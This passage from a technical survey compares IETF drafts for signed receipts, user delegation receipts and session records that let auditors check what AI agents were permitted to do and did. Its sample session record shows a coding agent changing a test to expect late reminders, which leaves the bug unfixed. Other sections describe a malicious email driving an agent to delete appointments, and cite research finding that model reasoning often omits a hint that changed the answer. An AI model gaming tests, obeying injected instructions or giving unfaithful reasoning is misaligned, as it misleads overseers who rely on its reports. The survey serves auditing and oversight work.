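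The draft does not mention patents, but ScopeBlind may still have some, since the IETF collects patent disclosures separately. ScopeBlind released the gateway under the MIT licence and the verifier under Apache 2.0, which contains an explicit patent licence. In June the IETF's records listed Farley's version 02 as an individual draft without a publication stream. Version 03 has an intended status of Informational, so it is not meant to become an IETF standard.

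### Toraman's format: chained receipts

NordenSoft's receipts come from what Toraman calls the governed boundary, the point where control software permits, refuses, postpones or dispatches an agent's action. A receipt for the calendar event might look like this, again with shortened values:

```
{
  "spec": "noa.receipt/0.1",
  "id": "receipt-2",
  "ts": "2026-05-14T10:00:00Z",
  "scope": { "chain": "agent-42-may" },
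  "agent": { "id": "agent-42", "principal": "HUMAN" },
  "action": { "id": "create_event", "canonical": "calendar.write",
              "riskClass": "LOW", "paramsHash": "sha256:5d0e...",
              "reversible": true },
  "governance": { "mode": "on", "verdict": "EXECUTED",
                  "sandboxed": false },
  "chain": { "seq": 1, "prevHash": "sha256:71ab...",
             "hash": "sha256:c93f..." },
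  "sig": { "alg": "ed25519", "kid": "key-7", "value": "Qm9v..." }
}
```

This receipt identifies the agent, but "principal" here means a category with four possible values, so HUMAN does not identify user-123 or anyone else. The risk class is the issuer's own assessment. The title and guests appear only as a hash (paramsHash). Toraman doesn't define how to compute it, so an auditor needs the operator's rule as well as the original data to check the hash.

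The verdict has seven possible values: ALLOWED, BLOCKED, DEFERRED, EXECUTED, FAILED, ROLLED_BACK and SIMULATED. Even EXECUTED means only that the control software dispatched or attempted the action, so the calendar service may still have rejected the request.

Every receipt belongs to a hash chain that starts at number 0, and a verifier must reject a chain with a gap or a missing start. It must also reject a chain in which the same agent appears with two different key identifiers, which stops some forgeries. Suppose the auditor also trusts a second company's key, and that company adds a correctly numbered and linked receipt to agent-42's chain in agent-42's name. The verifier rejects the chain because the key identifier has changed. If the company adds the receipt under a new agent name, however, the verifier accepts the chain, because the draft has no rule about which agents may add to it.

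Toraman guards against truncation with a "checkpoint", a signed note of the chain's latest number and hash, much like the one Sahu describes. A verifier without a checkpoint must report that it could not check for truncation.

### Why the August version claims less

Version 00, from June 2026, described receipts as records of what an agent did. In July, a review on the SCITT mailing list found that the draft's phrase "real-world outcome" combined three different claims. Toraman then changed the description in August to what the agent "was recorded as doing at the governed boundary".

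When a warehouse robot moves a pallet, a manager may have approved that exact move in advance, the robot's controller may have reported success, and the pallet may be in the right place. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. For example, the controller can report success after the pallet has fallen off. Toraman now states that a receipt proves none of the three, and forbids issuers from presenting receipts as proof of any of them.

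The new version also corrects two errors about hash chains. Version 00 said the format detected truncation within a presented chain, which is impossible without outside evidence. It also said a checkpoint was tied to the key that opened the chain, which is true only if the verifier has a separate list of the keys each agent may use. Another individual draft, written by Wilder about visits to physical sites, had already adopted the section with these errors, so Toraman warns implementers of Wilder's draft about them.

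The record has the same fields as before, but Toraman has tightened the rules for accepting it. Verifiers must now reject receipts with unknown fields, impossible dates or contradictory entries, so some receipts that were acceptable in June are invalid under the August rules.

As the claims narrowed, the intended status rose from Informational to Standards Track, which Toraman describes as the author's current intention. Toraman asks whether Experimental status would suit the draft better for now, because it does not yet register a media type, the standard label that tells a receiving system what kind of data it has. The narrower claims do make the draft a better candidate for a standard, because two companies can test whether their software accepts the same signature, but not whether a receipt shows what really happened.

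### Bare, wrapped and registered receipts

A bare receipt is the JSON record with its own signature. The auditor recomputes its hash and checks the signature with a key obtained separately.

To wrap the receipt, someone puts the whole record, including its signature, into a COSE envelope and signs the envelope. The two signatures may come from different keys, for example when agent-42's operator signs the receipt and an archive company wraps it. The inner signature shows which key added the receipt to the chain, and the outer one shows which key produced this envelope. Anyone with a trusted key can replace the envelope with their own, so the auditor must not treat the signer of the envelope as the author of the receipt.

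Only a wrapped receipt can go into a SCITT log. The signed part of its envelope must contain the issuer's name, the chain's identifier and a key identifier. The log service checks the signatures on both the envelope and the receipt, and confirms that the chain identifier on the envelope matches the one in the receipt. If it cannot find the key for the receipt's signature, it must refuse the receipt, because otherwise a trusted company could wrap a forgery and get a log receipt for it.

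Registering a wrapped receipt adds a third party's proof that the log accepted it. A bare receipt must be wrapped before it can be registered. Registration also reduces privacy. SCITT allows an issuer to register only a hash of a statement, but Toraman requires the complete receipt, so the log's operator gets a permanent copy of the agent's name, the action and the time.

NordenSoft's own receipts don't yet qualify for registration. Its software omits the issuer's name and the chain identifier from the envelope, so a SCITT log may refuse it. Nobody has published a reproducible demonstration of registering these receipts in an outside log.

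### How far NordenSoft's software follows the draft

Toraman's register of the software's faults is unusually detailed, with 21 entries. NordenSoft has verifiers in five programming languages. In one test, Toraman gave each verifier five faulty receipts for a wire transfer that the issuer had classed as critical. One receipt marked the transfer as both executed and simulated, and another had a date in month 13. Every verifier accepted all five receipts. A company could later use the contradictory receipt to claim that the transfer was a simulation, and the other party could use it to argue that the transfer was real.

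The project's main compatibility test, which has 99 checks, passed at the same time. It compares the verifiers' verdicts with each other, so it misses any mistake they all share. Shared mistakes are likely because NordenSoft wrote the Python verifier from the TypeScript one and based the other three on the Python version. The results for deliberate tampering were better. In July an independent program checked NordenSoft's 23 published attack files and found an integrity problem in every one.

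All five verifiers also wrongly reported tampering when Toraman gave them a genuine, complete chain with a checkpoint signed by an attacker and no list of trusted keys. An outsider could discredit a company's genuine records this way by adding a single file. The August draft requires verifiers to report an unusable checkpoint as a problem with the checkpoint alone.

Farley publishes no comparable audit of ScopeBlind's software, so the length of NordenSoft's list is not evidence that its software is worse.

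### If someone steals the key

A thief who copies the operator's signing key on 1 June can forge a receipt dated 14 May. The signature will be valid, and nothing in the receipt will show when the thief made it.

Farley says all receipts signed with a compromised key become suspect. Issuers should replace their keys and publish the dates between which each key is valid, and verifiers should check those dates. Checking the dates exposes a forgery dated after the key's last day, but not one backdated to May. If the operator logs its receipts promptly, the date of the log entry exposes a backdated receipt. Farley suggests the public log Rekor for this. But the format does not require a log entry, so the auditor has to insist on one from May.

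Toraman states that the format cannot address a stolen key, and it has no way to replace or revoke keys. An operator that changes its key has to start a new chain. NordenSoft's main verifier goes further than the draft and rejects every receipt signed with a retired key, because the date in a receipt cannot prove that the signer made it before the theft. This rule rejects the thief's backdated receipt, but also the operator's genuine receipts from May.

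The feature also has a fault. NordenSoft's main verifier can read a key file that includes retirement dates, but the other four can't. When Toraman gave them an unaltered chain and such a file with the correct key, all four reported tampering.

### If the operator signs a false record

The operator can sign a receipt for create_event when the agent actually deleted three events. The receipt is valid in both formats if its fields are correctly formatted, and neither the signature nor a log entry would show that it is false.

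Farley's version 03 partly fixes this by letting a receipt include evidence from other parties. For example, a separate consent service could sign a claim that user-123 had agreed to calendar changes, and the gateway could add the claim to its receipt. The auditor should count the claim as independent evidence only after checking the service's signature with a key obtained from outside the receipt. The auditor must also know that somebody other than the operator controls that key, because otherwise the operator could create a second key and sign the claim itself.

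Even a genuine claim might not concern the event in the receipt. The service signs the type of evidence, its state, a reference and usually a time, but nothing about the tool or the gateway's decision, so the operator could attach the same signed claim to many receipts. The auditor has to judge whether the reference and time fit the event.

Toraman's receipts can name a person who approved the action, but the name is only text supplied by the issuer. An operator could enter user-123 even if user-123 had never seen the request. Verifiers also cannot contradict an issuer that consistently labels a real action as a simulation.

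Toraman's draft leaves stronger evidence for separate signed documents, which have to refer to the receipt by its hash because a verifier must reject any receipt with extra fields. Two more Toraman drafts from August 2026 develop this approach. One defines a common value that lets records from different parties refer to the same action. The other covers payments, where a verifier can compare the operator's account with a public ledger. The calendar event has no equivalent yet, so the auditor would still have to ask the calendar service.

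Another individual draft, draft-rampalli-scitt-capsule-provenance-binding, covers attaching provenance for an agent's authority and memory to an action record. This provenance would help show who gave agent-42 its permission and where the stored facts behind its decision came from. With Toraman's format, it would have to go in a separate document that contains the receipt's hash. With Farley's format, the evidence list inside the signed payload can include references to such material, though not the memory's contents.

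### If the receipt contains its own public key

A forger can sign with a newly generated key and enclose the matching public key, and software that relies on the enclosed key will report a valid signature.

Farley calls this "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it creates false confidence. Verifiers must ignore an enclosed key unless a trusted outside source confirms it. Farley added the rule after a public stress test of an earlier version revealed the weakness. He has also published test files with forged receipts that verifiers must reject. Software may keep an option to accept enclosed keys while users migrate, but the option must be off by default, show a warning and be removed in a later release.

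Toraman's receipts have a field for a key identifier but none for the public key itself, and a verifier must reject as malformed any receipt that adds a public key. The COSE envelope may include a certificate, but the verifier must be able to find the key without it.

Both drafts prevent the forger from choosing the key, but the auditor still has to get the right one. Farley allows several sources, including the issuer's website, a signed entry in the domain name system, and a key that the auditor's own staff have configured. A website's security certificate shows that the key list came from a particular domain. If the operator controls that domain, it can replace the list, re-sign an altered history with a new key and present that history as the original. To detect this, the auditor would need a copy of the key list, or of some receipts, saved before the dispute.

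Toraman assumes that the verifier has a set of trusted keys and does not specify where they come from. An optional list, which the operator vouches for, connects each agent to its permitted keys. Without that list, a valid signature shows only that the receipt was signed with one of the trusted keys, and the holder of any other trusted key could have written agent-42's name in it.

When a receipt is wrapped in a signed envelope, NordenSoft's software also applies this list to the envelope's signature instead of the receipt's. In Toraman's test, a receipt was labelled as coming from an agent called alice, but the key that signed it was not authorised for any agent. The software accepted the receipt because alice's authorised key had signed the envelope. It also rejected a genuine receipt from alice because another company had wrapped it.

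A SCITT log could do part of the auditor's work, because Toraman's draft requires the log service to confirm that the key on the envelope belongs to the named issuer before it registers a receipt. The draft gives no method for this, so each log service would have to find its own. An auditor who has had no dealings with agent-42's operator therefore needs a third party to vouch for the operator's key, and neither draft specifies who that should be.

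## Delegation receipts: signing the permission before the agent acts

An action receipt contains only the operator's account of what user-123 permitted. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026), who works under the name Authproof, proposes that the user sign the permission before the agent starts work. The signed object, called a delegation receipt, would give the auditor evidence of what the user allowed and when. It would not be evidence of what agent-42 did, because the user signs it before the agent acts.

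### What the user signs

The operator shows user-123 the instructions it plans to give agent-42, with a proposed list of permissions and a time limit. User-123 reviews these and signs them with a private key. The signed receipt then goes to an append-only log, which returns a timestamp and an inclusion proof. Agent-42 may not act until that proof arrives.

For the calendar event, the main parts of the receipt might look like this, with shortened values:

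```
{
  "receiptId": "rec_a3f8...",
  "schemaVersion": "1.0",
  "scope": {
    "allowedActions": [
      { "operation": "read",  "resource": "email" },
      { "operation": "write", "resource": "calendar" }
    ],
    "deniedActions": [
      { "operation": "delete", "resource": "*" }
    ]
  },
  "boundaries": ["deny:delete:*", "deny:execute:*"],
  "timeWindow": { "notBefore": "2026-05-14T09:00:00Z",
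                  "notAfter":  "2026-05-14T11:00:00Z" },
  "operatorInstructionsHash": "sha256:e10d...",
  "operatorInstructions": "Arrange meetings that the user requests.",
  "modelCommitment": "sha256:77b0...",
  "publicKey": { "kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "x": "9kQ2..." },
  "signature": "Zx81..."
}
```

The scope lists the only actions the agent may take. The boundaries are prohibitions that the operator cannot lift later. Nelson does not allow the scope to be written in ordinary sentences, because software cannot reliably decide which actions a phrase like "manage email" allows.

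Nelson's sample receipt contradicts itself. It allows the agent to write to the calendar, but its boundaries include "deny:write:*", which the draft defines as a ban on writing to any resource. Software that followed the rules would refuse every calendar event. Nelson's recommended default boundaries include the same line.

A correct receipt can still allow more than the user wants. Nelson gives the example of a user who authorises "write to calendar" without meaning to let the agent delete every event. To prevent this, the draft proposes first running the agent in a simulation, with a fake mailbox and calendar, and basing a proposed scope on what the agent tries to do. The operator or the user then reviews a plain-language summary. For operators who trust their agent, a guided mode approves the proposed scope automatically. That mode produces an accurate list of what the agent does, but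 it doesn't ask the user whether the agent should be allowed to do those things.

### The checks before each action

Before agent-42 creates the event, it has to run a series of checks and stop if any of them fails. Nelson listed seven in the first version:

1. Has anyone revoked the receipt?
2. Is the signature valid for the public key in the receipt?
3. Is the time within the permitted window?
4. Does the scope allow this action?
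5. Does the action break a boundary?
6. If the agent is about to run a program, does the program's hash match the one the user approved?
7. Do the operator's current instructions have the same hash as the instructions in the receipt?

The event at 10:00 passes. An attempt at noon would fail the third check, and deleting three other events would fail the fourth. If an action fails the fourth check, the agent may ask user-123 to sign a "micro-receipt" for that one action. Nelson warns that a malicious operator could send so many of these requests that users stop reading them.

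The June version has 15 checks. Most of the new ones apply only if the receipt contains a particular field, such as a hash of the agent's tool descriptions, which shows whether the tools have changed since the user signed.

Some of the new checks fail as written. For example, the replay check rejects a receipt that the agent has already presented in the same session. But agent-42 presents the same receipt for every action, so after reading an email it would be blocked from creating the event. Elsewhere in the draft, Nelson describes this check as blocking only simultaneous use, which would make more sense.

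Another check is meant to stop prompt injection, in which text the agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions from an attacker. The receipt can list trusted sources of instructions, and the agent must refuse an action if the instruction for it came from any other source. However, the agent's own software labels the source, and if the label is missing, the verifier skips the check.

Each session also has a running trust score, which starts at 100. By default, each detected prompt injection lowers the score by 0.8 points, so it takes 88 of them to bring it below 30, where closer scrutiny begins. The verifier separately scores each action for risk. Text that looks like a prompt injection adds 40 points, which is normally just enough to require approval. If the text contains nothing sensitive or internal, the threshold rises to 50, so the action could go ahead without approval. Nelson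 lets implementers change these numbers.

The most serious error concerns agents that pass work to other agents. Suppose agent-42 asks a second agent to send the invitations. Agent-42 issues a sub-receipt, whose permissions must be narrower than its own, and adds a signature linking the two receipts. The verifier checks this linking signature against the public key in the parent receipt, which is user-123's key, so agent-42 cannot produce a valid one without the user's private key. But the linking signature is optional, so an outsider could write a sub-receipt under user-123's receipt, sign it with a new key and leave out the linking signature, and the sub-receipt would pass verification.

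### Is the operator still a trusted party?

In April, Nelson wrote that the protocol "removes the operator as a trusted third party". Nelson kept that claim in the 19 May version, but two days later changed it to say that the protocol "reduces reliance on the operator as a trusted intermediary". Even the weaker claim depends on arrangements that the draft mostly leaves to the operator.

The operator shows user-123 what to sign. A dishonest operator could display "read your calendar" and submit an object that also allows writing. The first version required users to sign through WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, but the June version makes this optional. WebAuthn makes the key harder to steal, but its prompt normally shows the name of the website, not the permissions. A separate program that displayed the object before signing would help more, but the draft doesn't require one.

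The operator might not need user-123. The second check uses the public key inside the receipt, a practice Farley's format forbids, and no check connects that key to a person. The operator could therefore sign its own permission with a new key. Nelson acknowledges that an operator who could create the first receipt alone would defeat the protocol, but the 15 checks don't stop an operator from doing so.

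The operator also usually runs the agent, which undermines the check on instructions. The verifier hashes whatever text it receives as the "current" instructions. A dishonest operator could give the old text to the verifier and new text to the agent, and the hashes would match. The log could not expose this, since it contains only the instructions that user-123 approved. The receipt does prevent the operator from later claiming that the user approved different instructions, provided the key belongs to the user.

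Enforcement has the same weakness. Nelson concedes that compromised agent software could get permission from the verifier and then ignore its limits. The proposed solution adds two layers. First, the agent runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the processor that can prove which software it is running. Second, the core of the operating system checks a signed token whenever the agent opens a file, makes a network connection or starts a program. Nelson says all three layers are necessary.

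For agent-42, even that may not be enough. Creating an event and deleting one can use the same encrypted connection to the calendar service, so a rule about connections can't distinguish between them. The calendar service can, but the draft makes the agent responsible for checking the receipt.

### Measuring the model

A valid receipt doesn't stop the operator from switching to a different model after user-123 has signed. "Model state attestation" is Nelson's attempt to detect this. When the user grants the permission, the operator computes a hash of five items:

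```
SHA-256( model name || model version || hash of system prompt
         || hash of runtime settings || hash of receipt )
```

The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to the model. The operator signs the result, and the TEE attests to it. Software in the TEE repeats the calculation just before the agent runs and blocks the agent if the result has changed.

The five items don't include the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so an operator could retrain the model, keep its name and version, and get the same hash. A separate, optional measurement of the machine includes a "model hash". This could cover the weights if the operator has the file, but the draft doesn't define how to compute the hash.

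The formula also appears to be circular. The receipt the user signs contains the model's hash, which depends on the receipt's hash, so neither can be computed first. An implementer could avoid this by leaving the model's hash out when hashing the receipt, but the draft has no such rule.

If the model runs on an outside provider's servers, the operator's machine can hash only the name and version that the operator requested or the provider reported. Nelson recognises that providers may update a model without notice and keep its name. If the version changes but the name doesn't, the agent stops by default until the user acknowledges the update. If the version label also stays the same, the hash doesn't change and nobody notices the update.

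The acknowledgement is also weak evidence. It is a function call with the value "userApproval: true", and the draft does not require the user to sign it, so the operator's software could make the call itself.

For a hosted model, only the provider could supply a real measurement, through remote attestation, and the draft has no procedure for requesting one. The commitment is therefore little more than the operator's signed statement about which model it intended to use.

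### Eleven versions in seven weeks

Nelson posted the first version, numbered 00, on 26 April 2026. Version 04 has the same date, and version 05 followed on 3 May. Version 10, dated 13 June, appears to be the latest and expires on 15 December unless Nelson replaces it. The document is an individual draft with an intended status of Informational. Nelson asked the SCITT group for feedback on 18 May in a message to its mailing list, *Individual Submission* (2026).

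Some of the revisions are clear improvements. The first version said that the log's hash chain prevented anyone from deleting records undetected. The June version says that a chain alone does not reveal truncation or equivocation, and recommends registration in an independently monitored SCITT log.

Between April and June, Nelson also renamed several required fields and reorganised the scope, so software written for the first version would not recognise a receipt in the new format. The draft's sixth check still looks for a list of approved program hashes that the scope no longer includes.

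The draft lists only one implementation, Authproof's own. Nelson describes it as an alpha prototype with 1,305 passing tests, and it uses a software mock instead of real hardware attestation. It meets the draft's standard profile, which makes the model check optional, but not the full profile. Authproof offers an open-source kit under the MIT licence and a hosted service with a free tier.

Pkg Stats' *AuthProof SDK* reproduces the documentation for version 1.4.0 of the kit, which predates the draft. The kit's timestamps come from the client's clock, which the draft forbids, and the documentation warns against relying on them for legal purposes. In one code example, the same private key signs the user's permission and the agent's action log, so a program with that key could write its own permission. Another example sends receipts to a log at an Authproof address, so the user would have to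 trust Authproof as well, unless independent parties monitored that log.

The kit can also compare an agent's recorded actions with the receipt and list any violations. It cannot detect violations in actions the agent did not record.

### How OAuth handles the same permission

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without revealing their password. An extension, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), covers one party acting for another. The operator's software sends an authorisation server a token that represents user-123, and can add one that represents agent-42. The server checks them and issues a new token for the calendar service, which might contain:

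```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com",
  "sub": "user-123",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-42" },
  "scope": "calendar.write",
  "exp": 1778756400
}
```

"sub" is the subject, the user who owns the account, and "act" is the actor. The last line is the expiry time, 11:00 on 14 May 2026. The authorisation server signs the token, with no signature from user-123.

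Nelson objects that the operator controls the OAuth permission, which is true if the operator runs the authorisation server. But if the calendar company runs it, the company normally logs user-123 in and displays the consent page, so the operator cannot misrepresent what the user is agreeing to. The calendar service can also refuse any request without a suitable token, even if agent-42's software is compromised. Unlike OAuth, a delegation receipt also records the instructions the operator gave the agent.

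With OAuth, the authorisation server withdraws the permission, often at the user's request. A service that checks tokens without contacting the server may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, so companies often make tokens short-lived. Under Nelson's protocol, the user or the operator can revoke a receipt by publishing a signed notice in the log, and the operator may also designate a platform authority to do so. Verifiers should check for new notices every 60 seconds in real-time systems. A verifier that works offline misses them, but the user can sign a receipt that forbids offline checking.

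A week later, when user-123 disputes the event, the token may be gone. Services have little reason to keep expired tokens, and storing valid ones is a security risk. The auditor would then depend on the authorisation server's records, which the company running the server could edit. A delegation receipt is meant to last, and anyone with the user's real public key can check it years later. But if the token survives, it may be better evidence of who gave the permission, because the server that issued it identified user-123.

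Tokens also preserve less of a longer delegation chain. If agent-42 passes the task to a second agent, the new token can name both, but only the server that issued it has signed it, so the auditor has to trust that server about the earlier step. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes adding a signed receipt for each step to record which server added each actor to the token.

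Nelson presents the delegation receipt as a complement to OAuth. The calendar service could require both a receipt and an OAuth token, and check the receipt itself before accepting the token. Software that the operator controls would then no longer make the decision. The service would still need a reliable way to find out which public key belongs to user-123.

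## Verifiable agent conversations: recording the whole session

A delegation receipt records what user-123 allowed, and an action receipt records one thing agent-42 did. Neither includes the conversation that led from the permission to the action. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for the whole session, from the first request to the agent's last reply.

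### Seven goals

The authors set seven goals for the format:

1. The recording should match the conversation that took place.
2. One extensible structure should fit most types of agent conversation.
3. Remote attestation, following RATS, should provide evidence of how the recorder made the recording.
4. A SCITT log should make the record auditable later and stop the signer from disowning it.
5. Investigators should be able to spot unauthorised tool calls, reasoning that conflicts with actions, and agents that perform worse in tests than in real use.
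6. Software should be able to translate different vendors' logs into the same format.
7. Companies should be able to use the records to show that they comply with regulations.

A data format alone cannot ensure that a recording matches the real conversation, because that depends on the software that writes the recording. Remote attestation could provide evidence that this software can be trusted, but the format has no field for that evidence, and the draft gives no procedure for producing it.

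For compliance, the authors compared 11 laws, standards and sets of guidance, including the EU's AI Act and the payment card industry's security rules. They found 11 common requirements, such as automatic logging, timestamps and protection against tampering. They recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, which satisfies the AI Act's six-month minimum. But they also report that companies providing cloud services to the US federal government must keep logs for 30 months.

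### Inside a record

The main part of a record is the session, which gives the model's name and provider and an ordered list of entries. In this shortened example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a calendar program:

```
{
  "version": "3.0.0-draft",
  "id": "record-71",
  "session": {
    "session-id": "session-204",
    "agent-meta": { "model-id": "example-model-1",
                    "model-provider": "example-ai" },
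    "entries": [
      { "type": "user",
        "timestamp": "2026-05-14T10:00:00Z",
        "content": "Reminders go out an hour late. Fix the bug." },
      { "type": "reasoning",
        "content": "The expected time in the test is wrong." },
      { "type": "tool-call", "call-id": "c1", "name": "Edit",
        "input": { "file": "test_reminder.py",
                   "old": "10:00", "new": "11:00" } },
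      { "type": "tool-result", "call-id": "c1",
        "status": "success", "output": "1 line changed" },
      { "type": "system-event", "event-type": "session-end" }
    ]
  },
  "recording-agent": { "name": "session-exporter" }
}
```

The agent changed the test to expect late reminders and left the bug in place. A fuller record would include the test run that followed and the agent's reply to the developer.

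There are five kinds of entry. Messages hold the user's prompts and the agent's responses. Tool calls give the tool's name and input, tool results give the output, and a shared call-id connects the two. Reasoning entries hold the text that some models produce before they answer or act. System events record what happens outside the dialogue, such as a permission change or the end of the session. An entry can contain other entries, for example when a product stores tool calls inside the agent's message.

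A record may also include token counts, costs, the working directory and the exact version of the source code. An optional part called file attribution lists which lines of each file came from a human, an AI model or both.

The schema requires very little. Every timestamp in the record is optional, even though timestamps are among the 11 common requirements, and a record with an empty list of entries is valid. No standard field identifies the user. The type "user" can mean a person or another agent that passed on the task. The "contributor" field, meant to identify actors, applies only to lines in files and has no place for a person's name.

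### Signing and registration

The recorder converts the finished record into bytes, puts them in a COSE envelope and signs them together with a protected header that names the issuer and subject. Because the signature covers those exact bytes, the format needs no canonicalisation rules. The operator can then submit the envelope to a SCITT log and attach the receipt.

Registration and signing are both optional. A 20 February working version of Birkholz, Heldt and Steele's *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (2026) explains that the schema accepts unsigned records so that developers can use them during development.

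The envelope also has an unprotected header, which can list the session's identifier, the agent's vendor and the start time. Software can use this summary to sort records without opening them. But the signature doesn't cover the header, so someone could change the vendor's name without invalidating the signature. An auditor has to check the summary against the record.

The recorder may sign only at the end of the conversation or at defined checkpoints, and until then the operator can change entries without detection. The format also has no field that links one checkpoint's record to the next, so an operator could withhold the part of the session in which the agent edited the test.

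The slides for an IETF meeting in March, also titled *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, overstated what the signature proves by promising "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". No signature can prove that, as the draft itself acknowledges, and an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. The IETF slides from July, *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, correct the claim. The format has a field for the recording tool, separate from the agent, so that an auditor can judge how independent the recorder was. This field is also optional, and the recorder fills it in.

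### Translating existing logs

Coding agents already keep session logs, but each product has its own format. The draft lists identifiers for five of these formats, those of Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Cursor. A converter renames the fields that have a standard name, so "callId" might become "call-id", and can leave any other field under its original name.

The conversion can keep everything the product logged, but Birkholz and colleagues allow receiving software to ignore the leftover fields. If one product stores the user's approval of an edit in its own field, another company's audit program may never read it.

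Much of the content inside the standard fields is also free-form. Tool names, inputs, outputs and types of system event stay as the product wrote them. One product's editing tool may be named "Edit" and another's "apply_patch", and an agent can also change a file with a general shell command. An audit program can find every tool call in any of these records, but it needs product-specific information to identify which calls changed files.

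Some logs also lack identifiers that connect calls to their results, so software matches them by position and could pair a call with the wrong result if several ran at once. The format does not require the operator to keep the original log, so an auditor may have no way to find a conversion error. An operator can avoid conversion by signing the original log, but the auditor then receives a log without the common structure.

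The first version of the draft reports no results from tests on real logs. Both it and the August version say that file attribution still needs validation on real session data. A comment in the February working version reports "4/5 agents" from an analysis of whether software could derive file attribution from existing logs, apparently meaning it could for four of the five products. The March slides link to an implementation on GitHub and say the format works with LLaMA and Copilot, among others, but the draft lists no log format for either.

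### What a session adds to a receipt

A receipt in Farley's format for the coding agent's edit would show that a gateway allowed a call to "Edit". Toraman's format would add a hash of the input. Neither receipt would contain the developer's request, so an auditor could not tell from them that the agent had changed the test instead of fixing the bug, but could easily see this in the session record.

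In the calendar dispute, a complete session record would contain user-123's request and the title and guests that agent-42 sent to the calendar service, so the auditor could compare them directly. It would also contain the service's response, but only as the recorder's copy, which the service would not have signed.

A session record can also help explain an action the user didn't request. Suppose agent-42 deletes a week of appointments after reading a malicious email. A receipt for the deletion looks the same whether the instruction came from the user or the email. In the session record, the email appears as a tool result shortly before the deletion, which gives the auditor a likely cause.

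But the session record may not show who made a request or whether they had the authority to make it, so the auditor would still need a delegation receipt or the authorisation server's records.

### Volume and private content

Session records can be very large because they include everything the tools return. If a coding agent reads a 50-kilobyte file ten times, the record can contain 500 kilobytes of file text, whereas ten receipts would need only ten short hashes.

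The same text may contain passwords, customer data or trade secrets. Reasoning entries can add sensitive guesses about a user's health or politics, even if the user never mentioned either. Encrypting the record helps, but the summary in the unprotected header stays readable. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone could also infer something about a conversation's contents from its token counts.

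The record also poses a security risk to the auditor. If an AI model reads the record of agent-42's session, the instructions in the malicious email could affect that model too. The draft requires software to sanitise such content before giving it to another agent.

Long retention periods conflict with privacy rules that call for prompt deletion. The authors suggest that operators could separate personal data from the audit trail, delete it when the required period ends, and keep hashes or similar values for later checks. But they don't define how to replace an entry with its hash, and removing an entry from a signed record breaks the signature.

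A related proposal would make it easier to remove individual entries. *vCon Agent Session* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) puts the agent's record inside a vCon, a file format that an IETF working group is developing for conversations such as phone calls. People and agents appear as parties, their visible messages form the dialogue, and the agent's internal steps go into a separate analysis section. An operator can store those steps as one block, which McCarthy-Howe recommends for archives, or store them separately so that it can remove a single reasoning entry before sharing the file. The shortened version would then need its own signature.

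The two drafts aren't yet fully compatible. In McCarthy-Howe's sample, the main part of the agent's record is named "session-trace", but the schema requires "session".

### What recorded reasoning proves

The payment card industry's guidance is that companies should, where possible, log enough to audit an AI system's reasoning. Reasoning entries may not fully meet this need, because an exact copy of the text a model produced does not show that the text describes what drove the model's behaviour.

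Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint led a model to switch to that answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

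A perfect record of one of these sessions would include the hint and the answer, but the reasoning usually wouldn't show that the hint had affected the answer. The researchers knew it had because they also asked the question without the hint. An auditor with a session record has only one run, so they can't make that comparison.

In the coding example, the model wrote in its reasoning entry that the expected time in the test was wrong. It may have changed the test for that reason, or because this was the quickest way to make the test pass, and an auditor can't tell which from the record. If the model had written that changing the test was easier than finding the bug, the auditor would have had a good reason to investigate. Recorded reasoning is therefore more useful to an auditor when it reveals a problem than when it contains an innocent explanation.

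Some model providers encrypt the reasoning, so the record contains only the encrypted text. An auditor can't read it without the provider's cooperation.

### Authors, versions and adoption

The draft gives no affiliations. Steele's email address is at a personal domain, Birkholz's is at ietf.contact, and Heldt's is at xor.tech. RFC 9334 listed Birkholz under Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute. An early schema, Birkholz and Heldt's *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (2026), credits the session records to XOR and the file attribution to Birkholz, so the session format probably began at XOR.

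That schema, from 18 February, had reduced the kinds of entry from seven to four. Two days later there were five, because tool calls and their results had become separate kinds.

Version 00 lapsed on 29 August, and Birkholz and colleagues followed it with version 01, dated 31 August. The goals, data model and signing method are essentially unchanged. Version 00 described numeric timestamps as seconds in one place and milliseconds in another, so a program could read a 2026 timestamp in seconds as milliseconds and get a date in January 1970. Version 01 uses milliseconds throughout, but its introduction still says that signing uses STD 90, the JSON standard, which contains no signing method.

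The authors presented the draft on 16 March 2026, in a ten-minute slot at an IETF session that looks for suitable groups to take on new proposals. They preferred a new working group for these records, with the vCon group as the alternative. According to the IETF's minutes, McCarthy-Howe and Birkholz presented the extension to the vCon group in July, and Jonathan Lennox suggested saying "AI agent" to avoid confusion with human agents.

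The August version still has the file name of an individual draft, so no working group had adopted it by then. The IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* page shows that McCarthy-Howe's extension already depends on the draft, while Kühlewind and Birkholz's audit architecture cites it only as background.

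## The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) is a proposed IETF working group that would standardise the links between records of what an agent was permitted to do and what it did. Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of Fraunhofer SIT started the effort in May 2026. Their architecture draft uses a calendar event as an example. An auditor who has the user's permission, the session record and a receipt for the event still has to establish that the three belong together.

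### The charter and the objections to it

Kühlewind and Birkholz submitted the first version of the draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), on 18 May and announced it the next day on the IETF's agent2agent mailing list. They posted a proposed charter at the same time and asked for comments within three days, because the deadline for requesting a BoF at the July meeting was 22 May.

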